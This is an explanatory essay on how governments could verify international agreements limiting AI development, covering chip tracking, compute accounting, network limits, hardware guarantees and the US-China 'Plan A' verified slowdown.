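Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they had to start very soon. Most of the methods they review still need years of research, but physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. They assume the hardest case, in which well-funded governments may try to hide violations.

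Chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors can count them at each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, and they could begin as soon as governments let them in. Servers in known places could also roughly locate new chips by exchanging signals with them. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This method depends on keeping a secret key safe inside the chip, and existing chips may not protect it well enough.

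The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. The main uncertainty is where existing chips are, since many left the factory before anyone planned to track them.

Large data centres are also fairly easy to locate. According to the commentary on *Article V* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty on superintelligence, intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are, but smaller ones are harder to find. Even fairly small sites may matter, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Power use indicates how busy a site is, but it's unlikely to show reliably what the chips are doing if the operator wants to mislead inspectors.

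Scher and Thiergart suggest checking declared training runs through "compute accounting". The operator records what each chip does, and the verifier checks whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified records account for 97% of that, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained. To hide a forbidden run of 10 million chip-hours in that remainder, the operator would have to spread it over about five months.

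The verifier also has to know that the records are true. It could rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to achieve. Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal connections and an external connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for large-scale training. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. It would be less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

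The content of a training run is much harder to verify. A compute total doesn't show what behaviour the developer rewarded, or whether the developer kept the model away from outside systems. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that could check such details without handing them to a rival:

1. Devices attached to the data centre's network record what enters and leaves its AI servers.
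2. The operator keeps the records. The verifier gets only a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. The verifier later picks a random sample, and the operator loads those records into an isolated computer system on the site.
4. That system checks the records against the agreed rules and releases only an answer in an agreed format.

Both sides' equipment would check the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya wants the system to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) of the price of the hardware it monitors. These are goals stated in a working draft, not results. The design also relies on guards and cameras.

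False alarms may be as much of a problem as missed violations. A record may fail a check because of cheating, a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. If the parties treat every failure as cheating, the agreement soon collapses, but excusing every failure as a fault leaves a cheater with little to fear. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical errors and agreeing in advance on how to investigate them.

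Engineers have begun to test one possible component of monitoring, a memory wipe that clears a machine and proves that nothing undeclared remains. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's report on experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips, estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because writing to disks is slow. Without the disks and other permanent storage, it would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore take up about 14% of the machine's time with storage included and 0.4% without.

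A safety test is useful only if the verifier has the right model, neither side can steal from the other, and the test measures something important. Some chips have protected areas that can run only code both sides have approved. The verifier could also confirm that the model it tests is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of these methods soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a powerful state. Even a secure test may not show how dangerous a model is. The results would also show each side how far the other has progressed, which could reassure or alarm the side that is ahead. The evaluators now embedded in American companies have an easier task because the companies invited them and no foreign government is involved.

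Algorithmic progress is probably the hardest thing to monitor, because an important idea may fit on a few pages. Interviews and whistleblower protections could help, and Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. They may work less well where employees have reason to fear their own government. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, an unchanged compute limit would, after five years, allow the equivalent of a training run 32 times larger.

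### Building the rules into chips

The parties could build some of the rules into the hardware instead of inspecting what chips do. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done or prevent it from doing forbidden work, and a secure enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

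Rivals would have to trust whoever built the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The parties would also oversee production and test a random sample of finished devices. If they test a share p of all devices, the chance of testing at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, a 99.3% chance when there are 5,000, and a 0.1% chance when there is only one. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a large secret training run than the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

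Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which chips only provide evidence from those in which chips also enforce the rules. They argue that such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. Gan's payoffs illustrate how enforcement might contribute. Under these payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile if its chance of succeeding undetected is at most 68%. If the chips block half of all attempts but don't report them, a would-be cheater loses nothing by trying, so the incentive to cheat remains. If the chips also report the blocked attempts and the other side responds, cheating can succeed at most half the time, and the agreement holds even without other monitoring.

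Blocking also protects the other side more directly than the threat of punishment does. With Gan's numbers, chips that blocked 90% of breakout attempts would cut the chance of success from as much as 68% to 10% or less. This should reassure a government that fears falling behind, especially if it doubts that its rival will respond rationally to threats.

The parties would still have to decide who can change the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring unanimous approval or a large majority, with a set of basic rules to fall back on. Unanimity protects each party from a rule that favours its rival, but also lets each party hold out for better terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model.

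Some chips would probably remain outside the system. Aarne and Petrie think that small numbers of these chips would not prevent the system from governing the most powerful models. Cankaya is more sceptical of trusted chips in general, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaws. Cankaya's design therefore relies on simpler devices and physical security.

### Plan A

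Many of these ideas appear together in Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Gan's summary, they reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and research is open.

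In the first step of the plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would tell the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, to supply only licensed customers. They would then locate existing chips and put all chips in data centres that both sides could audit. Astral Codex Ten says the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

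If one side held all of the missing 1.5% and could use it efficiently, a training run that takes two months on a tenth of the world's AI chips would take that side about 13 months. In the most optimistic part of the Plan A team's range, only 0.1% of the world's compute escapes monitoring, and the same run would take almost 17 years. Better algorithms would shorten both times. The difference is large enough to determine whether the other side has time to respond, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. The risk also grows with time, which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives as one reason the plan rejects a permanent pause.

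Open research would ease the conflict between transparency and security, because inspectors can't steal what is already public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that it would also let people learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. But the leader would give up its research advantage and keep only its advantage in compute. Publishing its methods would also make the two sides more closely matched, and Gan finds that such rivals have less time to respond to a breakout.

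Algorithms were a major point of dispute when the AI Futures Project announced the plan. One critic argued that researchers could publish a method efficient enough to make very powerful AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another participant thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, in which case controlling chips would also slow the search for better methods. A third asked what would keep the US and Chinese governments complying if both knew of a method they could use in secret. Publishing research doesn't solve that problem, and neither does keeping it secret while the two governments oversee each other's work.

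Continued growth in compute is a separate weakness because it limits how long a pause can hold. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example can hold. One alternative in the same discussion was to restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve. This would stop the compute growth that limits the pause in Gan's model, but AI progress would then depend on algorithms, where inspectors find it hardest to detect.

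### Which standards suit which methods

The outlooks below are rough judgements based on the methods above.

| Standard | What a verifier must establish | Main methods | Outlook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt at declared sites | The chips are off | Inspectors, cameras, power use | Feasible now, given access |
| Compute limit | No run exceeded the limit | Chip counts, compute accounting, network limits | Partly feasible now |
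| Pause in training only | Chips serve customers but don't train models | Network limits, sampled records | Needs development |
| Required safety tests | The tested model is the one in use, and the test is valid | Protected test environments | Simple versions feasible, tests still immature |
| Containment | The model can't reach outside systems | Network records, inspections | Needs deep access |
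| Delay before a new model helps build its successor | What the developer uses the model for | Sampled records, interviews | Hard |
| Incident reports | The developer left nothing out | Interviews, whistleblowers | Hard to prove complete |

A compute limit is easier to verify than a rule about how developers train or contain models, because inspectors can do much of the checking by counting physical objects. Compliance with the other rules depends on what happens inside the data centre, where the developer also keeps its secrets. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would combine several methods for checking how chips are used, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. The parties may not need to verify everything. The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that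 strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

The rule that is easiest to verify may be one of the hardest for a leader to accept, because the leader loses the most from it. A leader might prefer rules on testing and containment, which would not restrict its chips. But verifying those rules would require closer access to its models and methods, which could expose part of its advantage. Better privacy technology could therefore make an agreement acceptable even if it did not make cheating easier to detect.

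There is no public sign that the United States and China have tested any of these methods together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and using the new US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two governments could start with older chips that run only published models. Such a trial would expose few secrets, and it would show how long inspections take and how often the equipment raises false alarms.
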